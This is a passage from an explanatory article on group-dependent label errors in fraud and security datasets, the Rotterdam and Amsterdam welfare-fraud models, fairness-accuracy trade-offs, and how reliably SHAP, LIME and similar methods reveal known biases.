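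## When labels are wrong more often for one group

Fraud investigators don't learn whether the people they never check committed fraud, just as a bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid. If a dataset labels all the unchecked people as honest, some of those labels are wrong. When the share of wrong labels differs between groups, the dataset has group-dependent label error. Malware datasets could also have this error if antivirus engines missed more malware from one app store than from another, but the best-documented cases involve people.

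### Equal fraud, unequal records

Suppose groups A and B each contain 10,000 people who receive a benefit, and 10% of each group commit fraud. Investigators check a random 80% of group A and a random 40% of group B, and they catch everyone they check who has committed fraud. Everyone else goes into the records as honest.

| | Recorded as fraudulent | Recorded as honest | Recorded base rate | True base rate |
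|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 9,200 | 8% | 10% |
| Group B | 400 | 9,600 | 4% | 10% |

The records show twice as much fraud in group A as in group B. But most of the wrong labels are in group B, where 600 frauds are labeled honest, compared with 200 in group A. No honest person is labeled a fraud, so an auditor who searched group A for that error would find none.

Accuracy measured on these labels rewards a model for repeating the error. Suppose 1,000 people in each group have some warning sign, such as a missing document, and 800 of them are committing fraud. The investigators ignore the sign when they choose whom to check, so they record fraud for 640 of these people in group A and 320 in group B. One model flags everyone with the sign, and another flags only those in group A:

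| Model | Accuracy on recorded labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the sign in both groups | 93.6% | 96.0% |
| Flags the sign in group A only | 95.4% | 93.0% |

A developer who trusted the recorded labels would choose the second model, which misses every fraud in group B and flags honest people only in group A. Holding back a test set doesn't help, because the test labels contain the same error.

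Label errors can distort fairness measures in the same way. The first model flags 200 of the 9,000 honest people in each group, a false-positive rate of 2.2%. Measured against the recorded labels, the rate appears to be 3.9% in group A and 7.1% in group B, because those labels count undetected frauds as honest people. An auditor would conclude that the model discriminates against group B, even though it treats the groups identically.

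The error can also grow. If the investigators next checked only the people the second model flagged, they would record 800 frauds in group A and none in group B.

### Removing people, flipping labels and weakening proxies

Ceccon and colleagues compared this kind of error with a shortage of training examples from one group and with the presence of proxies. They used two collections of medical images and five tabular datasets about income, reoffending, local crime rates, employment and credit. The protected attributes were gender, marital status, ethnicity, age and skin type, and the models did not receive them as inputs.

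They removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data to create under-representation, and flipped the same shares of that group's positive labels to negative to create label error. "Positive" here means the desirable outcome, such as good credit or no further offence, so flipping a label is like recording an honest person as a fraudster. The wrong labels in the invented example favor group B instead, but in both cases one group looks worse than it should compared with the other.

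They left the test data unchanged so they could compare predictions with the original labels. They trained logistic regression, random forests and support vector classifiers on the tabular data and neural networks on the images, and repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives the average gap in true-positive rates (the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's). Its results for tabular data are from logistic regression. The last column gives the proxy AUC, which measures how well the other features predict the protected attribute.

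| Dataset and attribute | Original data | Whole group removed | 20% of labels flipped | All labels flipped | Proxy AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Compas, ethnicity | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime, ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables, ethnicity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
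| German credit, age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH chest X-rays, gender | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight cases, gender in Adult and gender in the X-rays. Flipping all the positive labels did so in six, all except Compas and Folktables, which have the weakest proxies.

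Proxies matter because they let a model apply a group's label errors specifically to members of that group. Suppose 80% of applicants with certain qualifications deserve a loan, 30% of these applicants belong to the disadvantaged group, and half of that group's positive labels are wrongly recorded as negative. If a strong proxy identifies the group, the model learns a probability of 40% for its members and 80% for everyone else. With no proxy, it learns 0.8 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5) = 68% for all of them. At a threshold of 50%, the lender would reject the disadvantaged group only if the model had the proxy.

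Wrong labels can do harm even when the gap is small. In Folktables, Compas and German credit, they lowered the advantaged group's true-positive rate as well. To test the role of proxies more directly, Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest ones from Adult and Folktables one at a time. Flipped labels then widened the gap less, especially in Adult, where the proxies had been stronger.

They also found that including people with unreliable labels in the training data can be worse than leaving them out. When 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels were wrong, removing the group from training gave a smaller gap in six of the eight cases. The evidence is weaker here, because the improvement was larger than its standard deviation only for marital status.

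### When under-representation does matter

These experiments removed people at random, which makes a group smaller without changing its makeup. In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) also removed people selectively from data about students. In one test, they were more likely to remove low-scoring members of the disadvantaged group. In another, they removed successful members of the disadvantaged group and unsuccessful members of the other group.

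Random removal again had little effect beyond shrinking the dataset. Selective removal also did little harm when the dataset was large and the features predicted the outcome well. With weaker features or only a few hundred students, it made the models less fair. Ceccon and colleagues' finding is therefore about under-representation alone, and they warn against using it as an excuse to neglect inclusion. If there isn't enough reliable data about a disadvantaged group for both training and testing, they recommend saving it for testing.

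### The Data Bias Profile

Ceccon and colleagues then looked for ways to detect each problem without a set of correct labels. They combine three measures into what they call a Data Bias Profile:

- The representation difference is the advantaged group's share of the dataset minus the disadvantaged group's share.
- The separation difference measures whether a model ranks positives above negatives less reliably when they belong to the disadvantaged group.
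- The proxy AUC is the same measure as in the table of results above.

The separation difference needs more explanation. A model's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Let $\text{AUC}_a$ and $\text{AUC}_d$ be this probability within the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. Let $\text{xAUC}_{a,d}$ be the probability that the model ranks an advantaged positive above a disadvantaged negative, and $\text{xAUC}_{d,a}$ the reverse pairing. Then

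$$\text{SD} = \frac{(\text{AUC}_a-\text{AUC}_d) + (\text{xAUC}_{a,d}-\text{xAUC}_{d,a})}{2}.$$

When the researchers introduced each problem separately, the measure for that problem rose and the other two stayed nearly constant. The main exception was Compas, where the separation difference barely changed when they flipped labels.

The profile can also suggest a remedy. Adult has strong proxies for marital status and a high separation difference, while Folktables is low on both measures. Removing the strongest proxy from each dataset made the Adult model much fairer and had almost no effect on the Folktables model, as expected from their profiles.

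However, the profile can't prove that labels are wrong. In the invented example, the separation difference is about 0.10, assuming that A is the disadvantaged group, honesty is the positive outcome and the model knows each person's group. If group A really had twice as much fraud and every label were correct, the dataset and the measure would be the same. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from real group differences. They also set no thresholds for how much bias is too much.

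None of these datasets concerns cyberattacks, so the sizes of the gaps can't be applied to security detectors, but the mechanism should still apply. Suppose a company's analysts examine every alert from contractors' laptops but only half of those from employees' laptops, and mark the rest harmless. A detector trained on the results could learn to treat any software setting that only contractors have as suspicious, even if the data has no field for employment status.

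The reassuring result about missing groups is less likely to carry over to cybersecurity data. Men and women in an income dataset have the same kinds of features, so a model can apply much of what it learned about one group to the other. But if a phishing detector is trained only on English emails, its training data contains few of the words in a Japanese email.

### Rotterdam's training data

Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model to rank them by risk of fraud and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients each year. The most detailed account is *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model, its code and, because of a mistake by the city, its training data.

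The training data labeled people the city had already investigated as "yes fraud" or "no fraud", and "fraud" included unintentional rule-breaking. The city had chosen some of these people at random and others through its risk model, anonymous tips or investigations of a particular group, such as all young men on welfare in one neighborhood. About half of the people in the training data had a fraud label, compared with 21% of those the city had chosen at random.

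This dataset leaves out people who weren't investigated, whereas the invented example labels them honest. The way the city chose people to investigate can still create a false link between group and fraud, a form of label bias, even if every label is correct. Lighthouse Reports gives an example in which women are selected through tips more often than men, and tips are better at finding fraud. Suppose 60% of tips but only 20% of group investigations uncover fraud. If three quarters of the women and one quarter of the men were selected through tips, and the rest through group investigations, the fraud rate in the data will be 50% for women and 30% for men, even if both commit fraud equally often in the city.

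To see how a characteristic affected the scores, the reporters made copies of the training data in which everyone shared the same value for it, such as one copy where everyone was a woman and another where everyone was a man. They then counted how many people in each copy scored above the high-risk threshold.

Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to exceed the model's threshold, and people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as those with good Dutch. The reporters also changed characteristics in combination. When they made everyone in the data a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they made everyone a single Dutch man.

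Younger people also received higher scores, and age was by far the most important of the 315 inputs. But only 52 people in the training data were under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample of the same size. The model therefore rated young recipients as risky based on very little data about people their age.

These tests show that the model treated groups differently, but not that wrong labels were the reason. The reporters did not receive the labels, so they couldn't compare error rates or check whether some groups really broke the rules more often. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report by the city's court of audit, had already warned that using low literacy as a proxy variable could bias the results and that the city had not done enough to prevent this. Rotterdam suspended the model that year.

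### Amsterdam's attempt to correct a model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model for deciding which new welfare applications to investigate. It used 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and excluded gender, nationality and age. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model's training data came from 3,400 past investigations.

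The labels recorded whether an application had been worth investigating, which the city admitted was partly a subjective judgment. More than half of the training examples were labeled as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of recipients. If a caseworker's unfounded suspicion of one group had affected the labels, the model could have learned that suspicion as a fact about the group.

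The city checked for this before using the model on live applications. It ran the model on earlier ones and had investigators re-examine those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
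| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth is worse for Dutch ones. The figures also imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this comparison were labeled as worth investigating, but the figures can't show how much of that difference was real.

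The city chose to equalize the second measure, the share of people in each group who were wrongly investigated. The model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants, while the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants.

### Reweighting the investigations

To correct the model, the city changed how much each training example counted. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. Among the other applications, it did the opposite. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups.

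A common version of this method gives each combination of group and label the weight

$$w(a,y)=\frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a,y)},$$

which removes the overall correlation between group and label. In the invented example, recorded frauds get a weight of 0.75 in group A and 1.5 in group B, and both groups end up with a fraud rate of 6%.

Reweighting does not correct the labels. Among people with the warning sign, the weighted share labeled as fraud is 57% in group A and 42% in group B, although the true share is 80% in both. With a threshold of 50%, a model given each person's group would still flag people with the sign only in group A. Reweighting can repair a dataset that contains too many fraudsters from one group, but it can't identify fraudsters recorded as honest.

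In Amsterdam, correcting one gap widened others. Lighthouse Reports found that the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The first model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and that gap grew too.

### Two accounts of the Amsterdam pilot

The city then piloted the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. Before the pilot, the model's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, reported that it treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

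According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, although its flags were about as likely to be right as those of the caseworkers.

The city gives a more favorable account on openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

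The small number of applications may explain part of the disagreement about bias. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. If the rate were 22% higher for women, the model would wrongly flag about 98 women and 80 men. Even if the model treated both groups equally, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time. The two accounts of false positives are harder to reconcile.

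A likelier explanation for the increase in investigations is that the model learned from data in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating. If the true share among applicants was closer to 7%, the model's log-odds scores would have been too high by about ln(0.93/0.07), or 2.6. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. However, the difference in base rates doesn't explain why the bias changed direction.

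The city stopped the project in November 2023 because it could not be sure of preventing discrimination. The Participation Council, which included welfare recipients and their advocates, had called for the project to be stopped in 2022. It argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. After the project stopped, applications went back to the caseworkers, whose process the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

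### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Researchers often describe a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. In the invented example, this trade-off appears on the recorded labels but not on the true labels. On the recorded labels, the most accurate model flags the sign in group A only and scores 95.4%. The most accurate way to flag equal shares of both groups is to flag nobody, which scores 94.0%, or 1.4 percentage points less. On the true labels, the most accurate rule flags the sign in both groups and already flags equal shares, so requiring equal shares does not reduce accuracy.

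Legast and colleagues tested this idea on real student records in which the two genders had similar results. They treated the original grades as correct, then created biased labels by lowering one gender's scores before deciding who had passed. They trained models on the biased labels, applied eight methods for making models fairer, and scored the predictions against both the original and the biased labels.

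The methods ranked very differently on the biased labels than on the original ones. Two methods that changed uncertain predictions in favor of the disadvantaged group looked poor on the biased labels, but their predictions came closest to the original labels. Other methods, including removing the gender field, looked good on the biased labels but lost a lot of accuracy on the original ones. Legast and colleagues conclude that there is no trade-off between fairness and accuracy when the test labels are free of unwanted bias.

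This conclusion depends on the assumption that the two groups really are alike. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* reports a similar argument by Wick and colleagues, who simulated fair labels and found that fairness and accuracy increased together. The 2025 paper also cites a result showing that a model can achieve the greatest possible accuracy and fairness together only if the protected attribute and the label are independent.

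If the groups really differ in how often they commit fraud, a detector that flags equal shares of both must make mistakes, even with perfect labels. For example, if 10% of one group and 4% of the other commit fraud, the detector's error rates for the two groups must add up to at least six percentage points. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) cites a general result of this kind.

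As with the bank applicants, calibrated scores can produce unequal false-positive rates. In a simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), they did so at every threshold for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. Using a different threshold for each group could equalize the error rates, but people with the same score would then receive different decisions.

The same source compares the gap in base rates to the gap in arrest data between more and less heavily policed communities. If policing caused the base-rate gap, the scores would be calibrated to arrests rather than crimes, and the unequal false-positive rates would partly reflect wrong labels.

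Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate how much accuracy a model must lose to be fair. Their method uses only each person's group and probability of a positive label to calculate the lowest possible error rate for each permitted level of unfairness. A developer can use it to check whether a model loses more accuracy than necessary. But if the probabilities come from a model trained on wrong labels, the method will estimate the trade-off for those labels. In the invented example, it would give the apparent accuracy loss of 1.4 points.

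Even when there is a real trade-off between fairness and accuracy, making a model fairer does not always require making it less accurate. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) notes that researchers have improved both together by collecting more data or accounting for bias in the data they had. The theoretical limit applies to the best model that the available information allows, and many detectors perform worse than that model.

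The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a recorded difference between groups is real, and no calculation on the recorded labels can settle that. Random investigations can help. If investigators checked 1,000 random people from each group in the invented example, they would find about 100 frauds in each, instead of the 80 and 40 they would expect from the records. However, they would also have to investigate about 1,800 honest people whom they had no reason to suspect.

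## Whether explanations reveal a known bias

An explanation of a model trained on recorded labels might show whether the model relies on an attribute that an analyst already suspects, but it can't show whether a correlation in those labels is real. Tests of whether explanations reveal this reliance give mixed results, partly because an attribution score can be high or low for reasons that have little to do with label bias.

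### A weak attribute at the top of the ranking

In the intrusion dataset that Mia and Pritom used, 87.4% of malicious sessions and 80.2% of benign ones had at least one failed login. Sessions with a failed login were malicious 13 percentage points more often than sessions without one, so the attribute alone is a weak predictor of the label. LIME still ranked it first for one of their neural networks, with a mean score of 0.35. If the score is in units of probability, as is usual when LIME explains a classifier, it is nearly three times the 13-point difference.

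Mia and Pritom added the attribute to the original data, deriving it from the number of failed logins, because the existing categorical features mattered little to their models. They also kept the count, which SHAP ranked first for their logistic regression, so the models received the same information twice, as a number and as a yes-or-no indicator.

### Two copies of one feature

Suppose two binary features, A and B, are identical in every example, and a linear model has a coefficient for each. Because A and B always have the same value $x$, the output is

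$$c + b_A x + b_B x = c + (b_A + b_B)x.$$

Only the sum of the coefficients affects the predictions. If the sum is 2 and half of the examples have the features, these are the SHAP scores for an example that has them:

| Coefficient of A | Coefficient of B | Score of A | Score of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 5 | −3 | +2.5 | −1.5 | +1 |

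All four models make the same prediction for every example, so no test on real data can tell them apart. But feature B could look irrelevant, important, or like evidence in the opposite direction. The training method determines how the model divides weight between the features. A penalty on squared coefficients leads to an even split, while a penalty on their absolute values is the same for each of the first three rows.

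An auditor who knows that two features are copies can add their scores, since the total is the same in every row. This is harder when the auditor doesn't know which features overlap, or when they overlap only partly.

### Possible reasons for the high rank

The failed-login indicator is not an exact copy of the count, but the count determines it completely. This redundancy could explain its high score. Suppose that the sessions with failed logins are split evenly among one, two, three and four failures, and that the log-odds of an attack are −0.66 + count − 2 × indicator:

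| Failed logins | Log-odds of an attack | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.66 | 34% |
| 1 | −1.66 | 16% |
| 2 | −0.66 | 34% |
| 3 | +0.34 | 58% |
| 4 | +1.34 | 79% |

The average probability for sessions with failed logins is 47%, so both base rates match the real dataset. In a model with no other features, the indicator would have a coefficient of +0.54 and a mean absolute SHAP score of 0.15. In this model, its coefficient is −2 and its mean score is 0.55, almost four times as high. The negative coefficient lowers the predicted probability of an attack, even though attacks are more common among sessions with failed logins. The model uses the indicator to correct the count, because a single failure is less suspicious than none in this example.

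A neural network could produce the same five probabilities from the count alone. The example also does not explain why the indicator ranked first, because the count would have a higher mean score, 1.18.

A feature may also affect predictions only through its interaction with another feature. Suppose that half of all sessions have a failed login, half take place at night, and the two are unrelated. If a session is an attack whenever exactly one of these is true, failed logins have no correlation with the label. But in a model that has learned this rule, changing that feature alone reverses every prediction, and SHAP gives both features the same importance.

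Neither explanation is established for Mia and Pritom's network. Retraining it without the count, and then without the indicator, would help show whether redundancy was responsible.

Redundancy also leads SHAP and LIME to test impossible sessions, such as one with four failures whose indicator reads "none". The model above gives that session a 97% probability of being an attack, compared with 79% for a real session with four failures. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that an explanation method that queries only examples consistent with the data's rules will give the same explanation for any two models that agree on all such examples. Methods that query other examples lack this guarantee. Explanations can differ widely even for a single model. On the NSL-KDD intrusion dataset, LIME and SHAP rankings for the same neural network had a correlation of −0.137.

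### Nine versions of the Adult dataset

Ruggeri and colleagues studied a pair of overlapping features in UCI Adult, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The protected attribute is sex, and a field called "relationship" reveals it for anyone recorded as a husband or wife. They trained neural networks on nine versions of the data:

| Version | Sex | Relationship | Other change |
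|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kept | Kept | None |
| 2 | Kept | Wife or other | None |
| 3 | Kept | Removed | None |
| 4 | Removed | Kept | None |
| 5 | Removed | Wife or other | None |
| 6 | Removed | Removed | None |
| 7 | Kept | Husband, wife or other | None |
| 8 | Kept | Kept | Equal numbers of men and women |
| 9 | Kept | Kept | Equal numbers, and equal shares of high earners |

With the original data, the model's predictions differed between men and women about as much as the labels did. Removing sex alone made the model favor women instead, as measured by equalized odds and equal opportunity. Removing both sex and relationship reduced the bias to a minimum, so relationship, a proxy for sex, also contributed to the bias.

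Equal numbers of men and women did not help either. Version 9, which also equalized the shares of high earners, gave the best combination of accuracy and fairness between groups.

They ran a smaller test on a German credit dataset, where no other feature reveals sex so clearly. Removing the sex feature left accuracy at 74.5% and lowered the gap in positive predictions between men and women from 12.7 to 7.4 percentage points. The test set had only 62 women, so these figures are imprecise.

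### Where the explanation tools disagreed

They then explained the predictions with SHAP, LIME and Anchors, which lists the few features that most influence a prediction. They used enough samples that repeated runs of SHAP and LIME gave nearly the same scores, so random sampling can't explain the disagreements between the two.

In LIME's explanations, being male always counted as evidence of a high income and being female as evidence of a low one. In SHAP's explanations, being male also counted as evidence of a high income, but being female sometimes counted as evidence of a high income and sometimes of a low one. Ruggeri and colleagues concluded that the model was biased because it favored men, not because it penalized women.

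That distinction depends on the background examples, as the scores for domain age did. If the model were the same but the background contained only men, sex would score zero for every man, and any effect of sex would appear in the women's scores.

LIME also gave contradictory results for working hours. When it grouped the hours into four ranges, their scores showed a clear trend, but without the grouping, the trend was reversed. The features that Anchors selected had higher SHAP scores than average, as one would expect, but lower LIME scores.

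### Individual biased predictions

An explanation could still be useful if it identified the people the model treated unfairly. To find these people without relying on explanations, Ruggeri and colleagues changed each person's sex, and "husband" or "wife" where it applied, then ran the model again. This changed 386 predictions in version 1.

SHAP scores separated some of these predictions from the rest, but LIME and Anchors did not. The scores that stood out were for working hours, so an auditor who looked only at the score for sex could have missed them. Ruggeri and colleagues do not report the share of the 386 that SHAP would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

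They also looked for people whose predictions differed from those of similar people. They tried seven definitions of similarity, most of them based on LIME scores, and found between 1 and 44 biased predictions in the resulting groups. None of the three tools could identify these predictions. LIME was unlikely to identify them when people had been grouped by similar LIME scores.

Changing the recorded sex changed 1,486 predictions in version 9, the fairest version for groups, almost four times as many as in version 1. The equal shares of high earners among men and women may be the reason. If men in the data still worked longer hours or had better-paid occupations, a model could predict equal shares only by treating men and women with the same hours and occupation differently.

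Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tested several ways to find such cases, also on Adult. Barach trained a logistic regression that used sex, race and whether a person was 40 or older. The test was to identify the 8% of decisions that changed when these attributes took the values of the advantaged groups:

| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Share of the attribution that went to protected attributes | 0.265 |
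| Membership in a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
| Closeness to the decision threshold | 0.883 |
| Change in score when the attributes change | 0.963 |

The last result is high almost by definition, because re-scoring also determined which decisions had changed. The attribution result is more informative, since an AUC of 0.265 is worse than guessing. Two invented applicants show how this can happen. Both need a score above zero:

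| | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected attributes | −2 | −1 |
| Strengths | 0 | +5 |
| Weaknesses | −1 | −4.5 |
| Total | −3 | −0.5 |
| Total without protected attributes | −1 | +0.5 |
| Protected share of attribution | 67% | 10% |

The protected attributes have a much larger share for the first applicant, whom the model would reject anyway, but they decide the outcome only for the second. In Barach's test, the model accepted 12.8% of people, so those near the threshold probably had strong qualifications, which would make the protected share smaller in the cases where protected attributes could change the decision.

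### Features that cancel noise

A feature can have a high attribution score even if it is uncorrelated with the label. Suppose a sensor reading is the sum of a signal and the current network load. The signal is +1 for attacks and −1 for benign traffic, and the load is −2, 0 or +2 with equal probability. A second feature records the load.

The load is the same on average for attacks and benign traffic, so predicting the label from it alone is no better than random guessing. The reading alone allows 67% accuracy, because readings of +1 and −1 can come from either attacks or benign traffic. Subtracting the load from the reading recovers the signal, and the model then makes no errors. The load is a *suppressor variable*, a feature that is unrelated to the label but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature.

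In this example, the model's output is reading − load. By the SHAP formula for linear models, the mean absolute score is 1.67 for the reading and 1.33 for the load. An analyst could easily conclude that a heavy load indicates benign traffic, although heavy loads are just as common during attacks. Using conditional averages lowers the scores to 0.67 and 0.33, but the load's score is still above zero.

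*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a similar problem with two features, one of them a suppressor. SHAP, LIME and several other methods gave the suppressor a nonzero score. Its coefficient can be more than twice that of the informative feature, so looking only at the top-ranked features does not solve the problem. An earlier experiment, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), also found that many popular methods performed poorly on data with suppressors.

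Some methods gave the suppressor a score of zero. One measures how each feature varies with the model's output. In the example, the output equals the signal, which is unrelated to the load, so the load scores zero.

The SHAP score is misleading by the standard of Wilming and colleagues, who count a feature as important only if it is associated with the label. But the model does use the load, and an auditor may want to know that.

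The difference matters when the suppressor is a protected attribute. If one office's employees normally log in more often, a detector might use the office to adjust their login counts. The office would then get a high score, but removing it from the inputs could cause the detector to flag more of that office's honest employees.

### Artifacts that the analyst doesn't know about

Detecting a bias from explanations is harder when the analyst does not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to images of one class, so that a model could use the artifact to predict that class. To confirm that a model relied on the artifact, they added it to other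 images and checked that at least 85% of the predictions switched to that class. They also trained normal models that did not rely on the artifact.

They measured how closely each explanation of a tagged image resembled an ideal one that highlights only the tag. A value of 1 means that the two are identical:

| Method | Hand X-rays, model uses tag | Hand X-rays, normal model | Dogs, model uses tag | Dogs, normal model |
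|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods highlight the tag when a model uses it, but also when a model doesn't. On the dog photographs, they highlight it only slightly more, or even less, when the model uses it. An analyst who saw the tag highlighted could therefore wrongly conclude that the model relied on it. The methods were worse at revealing reliance on the blurred background, which has no distinct shape to highlight.

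Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model. Without a warning about possible artifacts, participants gave the defective model a median rating of 3 if they saw any of three kinds of explanation and 4 if they saw none. A warning lowered the median to 2 for those who saw scores for named concepts, such as the tag. It remained 3 for those who saw SmoothGrad's highlighted pixels, so the warning alone did not make that explanation useful.

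Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that explanations contain more information than people can see. For each artifact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then tested whether a separate classifier could use the models' explanations to distinguish the two groups. When the explanations were highlighted pixels, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on images of simple shapes, compared with 50% for guessing.

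This classifier had learned from 140 models whose reliance on the same artifact was known, an advantage an analyst would lack. The result shows that explanations of the two kinds of model differ, but it does not show how someone with a single model could recognize an unfamiliar artifact.

### A watermark with and without a link to the label

The most direct recent test is by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A watermark appeared on 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third.

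The networks trained on the unequal version learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar test images but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the balanced version scored 0.89 on both test sets.

The explanations barely reflected this difference. All five methods tested assigned much more importance to the watermark than to the rest of the image, even for networks trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in its importance, while its relationship to the label in training explained at most 3%. The methods behaved much like a simple edge-finding filter that uses no trained model.

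In a 2019 study, researchers used an explanation method to discover that a classifier recognized horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues reproduced the highlighting, but their results suggest that the method would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier hadn't relied on it. To test whether a model relies on a suspected artifact, a researcher also needs to compare its explanation with that of a model that doesn't.

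These results don't transfer directly to tables of security data, which have no edges or bright shapes. SHAP as described here gives a score of zero to a feature that doesn't affect the model's output. In tables, the problem is more often that a model uses one feature to correct for another.

Other recent image studies support a narrower use of explanations. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a small patch to a growing share of the training images in one class. As the patch became more common, the explanations concentrated more on it, so they tracked a shortcut whose location the researchers knew. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, note that models can infer a patient's sex from a chest X-ray even when people can't see the difference. They propose comparing the importance of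 image regions statistically instead of inspecting images one at a time.

### When the analyst knows what to look for

The best evidence that explanations reveal bias comes from cases where researchers already suspect a specific feature. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested 16 variants of explanation methods on models that detect hate speech in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*. They listed words that identify a person's race, gender or religion, then replaced them with words for another group and measured how much each prediction changed. They considered a method useful if it gave those words higher scores in the predictions that changed most.

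Several methods did this well. In one test with 4,000 comments about race, the predicted probability changed by an average of 5.0 percentage points for the half with the highest scores on these words, and by 0.09 for the other half. This doesn't necessarily contradict Barach's result, because Wang and colleagues used the size of the score instead of its share of the total, and they measured any change in probability, even one too small to change the decision. They also found that raw scores worked better than normalized ones.

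Explanations were much less reliable for choosing the fairest of several models. None of the methods consistently matched the simpler approach of replacing the words in a separate set of comments and measuring the changes directly. Wang and colleagues suggest that training a model to be fairer also changes its attribution scores, so a model with lower scores is not necessarily less biased.

Explanations have exposed artifacts in security data too. For example, Arp and colleagues found play.google.com among a malware detector's strongest signs of a benign app. But an explanation exposes an artifact only if the reader recognizes it. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) reports that the minimum TTL was among the three most important features for both a benign flow and an attack. The paper treats this as evidence that the explanations work, because TTL does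 separate the classes in that dataset, and notes that TTL would not do so everywhere. A reader who knows how testbeds are built would also suspect that the detector had learned to recognize the testbed's machines.

Explanations may be less reliable for the groups an audit is meant to protect. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* warns that LIME scores can vary more for minority groups because the data contains fewer examples from those groups. A developer can also deliberately make explanations understate an attribute's influence.

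Changing the attribute and running the model again is a more direct test, but the analyst still has to know which features belong together. Changing the failed-login indicator from "yes" to "no" would also require setting the count of failed logins to zero, just as Ruggeri and colleagues changed "husband" to "wife" when they changed sex. Changing the indicator from "no" to "yes" would require choosing a number of failures, and in the invented example above, one failure would lower the probability of an attack while four would raise it.

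## How dataset audits find these correlations

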